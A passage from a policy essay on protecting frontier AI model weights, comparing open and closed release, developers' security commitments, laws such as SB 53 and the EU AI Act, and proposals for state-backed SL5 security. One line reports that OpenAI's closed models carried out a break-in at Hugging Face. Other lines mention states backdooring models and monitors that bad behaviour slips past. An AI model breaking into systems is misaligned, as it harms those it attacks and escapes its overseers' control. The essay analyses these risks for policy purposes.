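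Waiting for examples of harm might work for a closed model, because its developer can change it the same day, but not for a published one. Neither man has measurements of how a pandemic would unfold, so this case against publishing rests on how large and irreversible the harm could be.

**AI research** is harder to judge. It also takes thousands of processors, so publishing a model that speeds it up would mainly help large companies and states. If a rival state had already stolen the model, publishing it would let other countries with enough processors keep up, with less risk from small groups than publishing a biological capability would carry. If nobody had stolen it, the leader would lose the time its lead gives it for testing. Either way, the developer could instead give access only to the few allies able to use the model.

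### Between keeping and publishing

Defenders can use a model even if its weights stay secret, which weakens the case for publishing them. The makers of Firefox, for example, fixed bugs with Mythos Preview while Anthropic kept the weights.

Developers could also delay publishing their weights. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that companies receive legal protection to cooperate against theft and distillation without breaking competition law. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The paper accepts that few models will be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and harmless to the companies' business. A schedule would let developers wait until a model was no longer ahead, so that publishing it would not give rivals the months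 of progress a thief would gain.

Safety evaluation before release matters more for a published model than for a closed one, because it is the last chance to stop the release. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and reports that the model met the thresholds in the company's own framework. Detailed results are on the model's page, and a full report is to follow. People who obtain the weights can remove safety training, so a useful evaluation would test the model after an attempt to remove that training. However, open-weight models from US companies are reportedly exempt from the US government's voluntary safety review of new frontier models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

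Governments have few ways to make up for a missed test once a model's weights are published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at that stage, but only at the right chokepoints.

### When security concentrates power

If a developer reaches SL5 and no thief ever gets in, a very powerful model might belong to one company, or to one government that controls the company. Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous scenario is one where leading companies train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. Both fear a powerful model that nobody outside can check, but they disagree about whose it would be. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that Anthropic's concern is about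 capability in the wrong state's hands, which may be correct as American policy but "is not a safety argument".

Security measures limit who can copy the weights, but not what the company's leaders, or a government with power over them, use the model for. A company with perfect security could still use its model to spy on competitors or influence an election. Some security measures also make abuse harder to detect. At SL5, so few people see what the model is doing that an employee who noticed something wrong might be the only witness, and might fear that reporting it would look like a leak.

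Keeping weights closed also does not make a developer careful. OpenAI's closed models carried out the Hugging Face break-in, which Mishcon de Reya calls the most instructive recent event in the debate.

Publishing helps with this in some ways, because researchers can examine the model and its developer can't cut off a customer who displeases it. But publishing the weights doesn't distribute the processors needed to run them. Somebody with two desktop computers can run one or a few copies, while a company with a large data centre can run hundreds of thousands. Zuckerberg expects law enforcement to stay ahead of criminals because it will have more computing power to run the same models. By the same reasoning, big companies and governments would stay ahead of everyone else. Critics also doubt that spreading the technology would protect people. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute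 considers Meta's path one of human "disempowerment" and wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development (Fortune, 2026).

Zuckerberg recognises the problem of computing power. He writes that a self-improving AI system might become so efficient that, with a fraction of the world's processors, it had more intelligence than everyone else combined. He proposes that companies such as Meta build enough data centres and devote most of that capacity to people's own goals. This relies on the companies keeping their word, since publishing weights would not make them do so.

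### Measures that serve both ends

Outside audits could help protect the weights and also check the company that holds them. A developer at SL3 already logs who uses the weights. If independent auditors received a copy of those logs that the company could not alter, they could look for both intruders and improper use by managers. Auditors would add a few insiders, but they could read the logs and question the model without being able to copy it. The audits would need to cover models that the company uses only internally, because nobody else outside the company sees those.

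Under Meta's new arrangement, Zuckerberg has given independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. That is a real limit on a chief executive who, as he acknowledges, controls the company. But under those rules, the directors would not review a model that Meta never released.

**Wider supervised access** would let more people benefit without creating more copies of the weights. Developers could verify the identity of security teams, universities and allied governments, then give them accounts with fewer refusals. Confidential computing, once mature, might ease Hugging Face's other concern by hiding customers' data from the provider. The developer shouldn't decide alone who qualifies, since it could favour its friends and shut out its critics. An outside body could set the criteria and hear appeals.

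Zuckerberg's plan to share models with the government before their training is finished is less secure than it seems, because each unfinished version is another set of weights that could be stolen. The NSA lost its own hacking tools, so a developer has good reason not to rely on an agency to guard a copy. Officials could avoid this problem by testing the models on the developer's own servers. One government would still have access to the most powerful models before anyone else, so auditors would need to see the government's logs as well as the company's.

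## Why do developers guard weights less than the risk calls for, and what could change that?

A developer pays the whole cost of guarding its weights but suffers only part of the harm if somebody steals them. Suppose a security measure costs 50 units and removes a 20 percent chance of theft. A theft would cost the developer 100 and society as a whole, including the developer, 1,000. On average, the measure would save the developer 20, so the developer declines to pay 50, even though society would save 200.

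These numbers are illustrative, but a real developer's share of the loss may well be small. After a theft, the developer still has the model and its customers, and thieves can rarely make money by publicly reselling the model. If a foreign intelligence agency copies the weights and uses them secretly, the developer's sales may not change at all.

### Why competition makes it worse

Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, gives two reasons why the market produces too little security. The first is an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the company. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, he points out, the company's profits are unaffected in peacetime. The second is a race to the bottom, in which a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't.

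An agreement among companies would help with the race but not with the externality. Suppose the measure also delays a launch, which costs the developer another 30 in customers lost to rivals. If every rival had to adopt the measure too, nobody would lose those customers, but the measure would still cost 50 and save the developer only 20. The agreement would change the decision only for measures that cost less than they save the developer. If a measure cost 15 and saved 20, a company acting alone would reject it because the lost customers would bring the total cost to 45, but it would be worth buying if every company had to buy it.

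Companies do have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property, as Nevo acknowledges, so they have some security, but too little. Part of the shortfall may also be an honest mistake, because a company that has never caught a state intruder could easily conclude that no state is trying to break in.

### What strict security does to research

The limits that strict security puts on researchers may be a bigger drawback than its expense. Researchers wait for approvals and share results with fewer colleagues, and they may be unable to take detailed results out of the protected network, because those results can reveal a lot about the weights.

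Strict security rules also cut researchers off from outside software. AI researchers rely on many free packages, some maintained by a single volunteer, and any of them could carry malicious code. A company can write its own replacements, but that takes engineers away from other work, and with fewer users, the replacements' flaws are less likely to be found. If the rules also kept researchers from using the newest AI models as assistants, they would slow research more as those models got better at it.

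Some safety researchers argue that security slows their work more than it slows work on capabilities. Much of today's safety research consists of many small experiments on the newest model, such as trying a new kind of safety training and then looking for bad behaviour that gets past a monitor. If every approval takes a day, a team that runs 20 two-day experiments, each building on the last and needing its own approval, takes 60 days instead of 40, while a 90-day training run that needs one approval takes 91.

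The comparison exaggerates the difference, because capabilities researchers also run many small experiments before a big training run. A company could approve routine experiments automatically, let safety researchers work inside the protected network, and use older models when they are good enough. But the example shows that slow approvals hurt most where researchers learn by trial and error. A company that tightens security without hiring people to process the approvals will probably damage its safety research.

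How many people should have access to the weights is especially contentious. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people, and others thought that unjustified. If 0.5 percent of staff leak, as Dean assumed, a group of 1,000 almost certainly includes a leaker. The chance is 39 percent for a group of 100 and 14 percent for a group of 30. Moderate cuts therefore do little to prevent insider leaks, and cuts deep enough to work would shut out most of the company's researchers.

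RAND's compromise, letting people use a model without being able to copy it, is less disruptive. Anthropic (2026) lists controls the company planned in October 2024, including research tools that give no direct access to the weights, and temporary access that another employee has to approve. The company also planned to place fake model weights on its systems to detect anyone who accessed them.

Anthropic has since tried to find out how much productivity it would lose under stricter measures. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a small-scale trial of isolated networks with a few limited remote connections. In October, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reported that most of the effort had gone into running real workloads in test environments to measure this loss, but it gave no figure. In May, Anthropic had delayed the trial by more than four months to concentrate on more ordinary improvements,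 and doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it was planning to run some models for users in isolated environments "in the near future".

### What the developers promise

Most large developers have published a policy on severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, found that 11 of 12 such policies covered the security of model weights. The promises of three leading developers differ a good deal:

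| Developer and model | Protection | Attackers it should stop | Attackers it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation | SL2+ | Lone professionals, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals | States |
| Google: a substantial speed-up of AI progress | SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | States |
| Google: full automation of AI research teams | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | Most standard state operations | Top-priority state operations |
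| Anthropic: help for people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | "ASL-3", its own standard, or better | "Most attackers" | Sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state |
| Anthropic: full automation of AI research | Security research projects and close monitoring, with no set level | None named as a standard | Not stated |
| OpenAI: "High" capability, a significant increase in existing dangers | "Appropriate security controls" | None named | Not stated |

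In April 2026, Google raised the security level it recommends against misuse from SL2 to SL2+. Nevo criticised SL2 because it leaves out crime syndicates and insiders. SL2+ adds background checks for staff with sensitive access, dedicated insider-risk teams and a round-the-clock search for intruders. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, welcomed the change but found that the framework still relies on Google's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

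For models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, Google stops at SL2+ because the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. This is reasonable for direct theft, but those people could still get the weights from a more capable thief. For models that speed up AI research, Google argues for SL3. It sees less need for stricter security because it expects the speed-up to come from combining models with the company's workflows, not from the model alone. But a thief who reached the weights might also take the software for those workflows.

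Anthropic now promises less than it once did. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Like Google, Anthropic justifies this as a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore recommends roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research or replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, but doesn't promise to reach that level alone.

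Anthropic excluded theft by insiders from its security standard in May 2025. It reasoned that the danger from ordinary weapons knowledge comes from many people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. But one employee can be enough, as the leak of Mistral's model showed. If an insider published the weights, many people could use the model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic fears. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that AI companies restrict everyone inside them, including the chief executive.

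Anthropic makes one strong promise for when it is ahead. It will delay development if it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise covers the period when a leader's security matters most, but clear evidence about rivals is rare, and Anthropic would stop delaying once it no longer believed its lead was significant.

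Better security may also arrive after it is needed. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but its main package of security improvements is due on 1 July 2027. It aims to complete a strong majority of them, not all.

OpenAI's framework, in the version that METR compared in December 2025, requires security controls during the development of models with High capability. For "Critical" models, which could create an entirely new kind of severe threat, it requires safeguards during development even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. Starting early is sensible, but Nevo objects that OpenAI commits to no concrete measures or benchmarks. Because the framework doesn't specify which attackers the controls should stop, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise.

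Such promises can narrow the incentive gap by making failure embarrassing. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone who developed the idea of these policies with METR, describes them as a way to make companies work urgently on protections, even if the commitments are not ironclad. The threat of embarrassment works poorly for security, because the public rarely learns about a theft and can't inspect the defences.

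### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it does not define "adequate". The accompanying code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, requires signatories to set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. Signatories must also consider any other attackers they expect, which could include states.

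The code thus comes close to requiring protection against RAND's OC3, but it sets no security level and lets each company decide whether to guard against states. It also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from such a model.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law binds developers to what they publish, but they still choose what to promise. Anthropic, for example, has a separate compliance document for SB 53, so California may not be able to enforce everything in the company's scaling policy.

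New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 called for protection against unauthorised access "including by sophisticated actors", which could mean anyone from a criminal gang to a leading state. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments based largely on California's law.

None of these laws sets a RAND level, and their penalties may be too weak to close the gap. In the opening example, the developer would buy the measure only if a theft cost it at least 250, so a fine would have to add at least 150 to its loss. If only one theft in five were discovered, the fine would have to be 750. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training a model. The state also requires developers to report a weight theft as a safety incident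 only if it leads to death or injury. A foreign agency that stole a model to speed up its own research would cause neither, at least at first.

### A government push to SL5

Nevo's main proposal is a two-to-three-year national effort to make SL5 possible. The White House would coordinate the defence, commerce and energy departments and the intelligence agencies. They would pay for tamper-resistant hardware and mathematical checks of software, help companies vet staff, and have government hackers attack strategically important AI systems every quarter. Small pilot data centres would come first, followed by full-scale ones that the government would own and run with private partners. Nevo estimates that the large facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

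Government-funded research would deal with the externality directly, because taxpayers would pay for protection that mostly benefits the public. If it cut the developer's cost from 50 to 15, the measure would be worth buying even without a law. It would also supply necessary equipment that doesn't exist yet, which no fine can do.

Nevo proposes only the option of SL5, so that the programme doesn't slow AI development by itself. The main objection is that a company in a close race might leave the tools unused, because a government grant doesn't make up for months of slower research. Some rule or contract would have to require SL5 once a model became dangerous enough.

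The pilot facilities would also run finished models instead of training new ones. Nevo suggests that they could take in models in an emergency, if those models are found to be critical after training, but a thief may already have a copy by then. Government ownership of the safest data centres would worsen the concentration of power, since officials could decide whose models to protect.

### Sharing secret warnings

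Intelligence agencies probably know more than AI companies about which states are trying to steal weights, and how. Nevo wants the agencies to collect information specifically on threats to AI systems, issue regular and emergency warnings, and speed up security clearances so that key staff at the companies can read them. The companies should also share information with the agencies, which is partly what Khanna's letters to the companies asked for.

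Warnings can change a company's decision if it has underestimated the risk. Suppose the developer in the example thinks the measure removes a 20 percent chance of theft, but intelligence shows that the true figure is 60 percent. The measure then saves the developer 60, so it is worth paying 50 for. If the 20 percent estimate was right, the warning changes nothing. Sharing information can correct a mistaken estimate, but it doesn't remove the externality.

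The proposal also has practical difficulties. An agency may hold back its most useful warnings to protect its sources, and a cleared manager may not be allowed to explain a warning to the engineers who have to act on it. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens and would struggle to get clearance. Even so, the proposal costs much less than SL5 data centres and could start sooner, so it would be better to write warnings that uncleared engineers can use than to abandon the idea.

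### Approval before training

The argument for requiring approval before training is that a thief can take a model before anyone has deployed it. Developers save copies throughout a training run, and a nearly finished copy may be almost as useful as the final one. Google runs lighter checks for dangerous capabilities during development and does its full assessment before a new model's first release to outsiders. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish a risk analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, while a thief with a fast connection could copy the weights in a day.

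Approval also removes the race to the bottom among the companies it covers, because none could gain by skipping security work. In the opening example, the kind of regulator that *Certified Safe* proposes could require the measure that the developer declined. Anthropic thinks the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to judge developers' safety arguments, though it does not say they should do so before training.

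The usual objection to requiring approval before training is that nobody knows at that point what a model will be able to do. A regulator would have to rely on something measurable in advance, such as planned computing power, which would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones trained efficiently. Approval could also take months, while foreign developers outside the regulator's reach carried on. If the delay gave the lead to a less careful developer, the rule could do more harm than the thefts it prevented would have done.

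A regulator could avoid part of this problem by approving data centres instead of models. Inspectors can check who has access to a data centre and how fast data can leave it without knowing what the next model will do. A developer with an approved site could start new training runs up to a certain size without waiting. The regulator would have to reinspect sites regularly, because staff, software and attackers all change. It would also have to guard its inspection reports, because a spy could use them to find each company's weakest defences.
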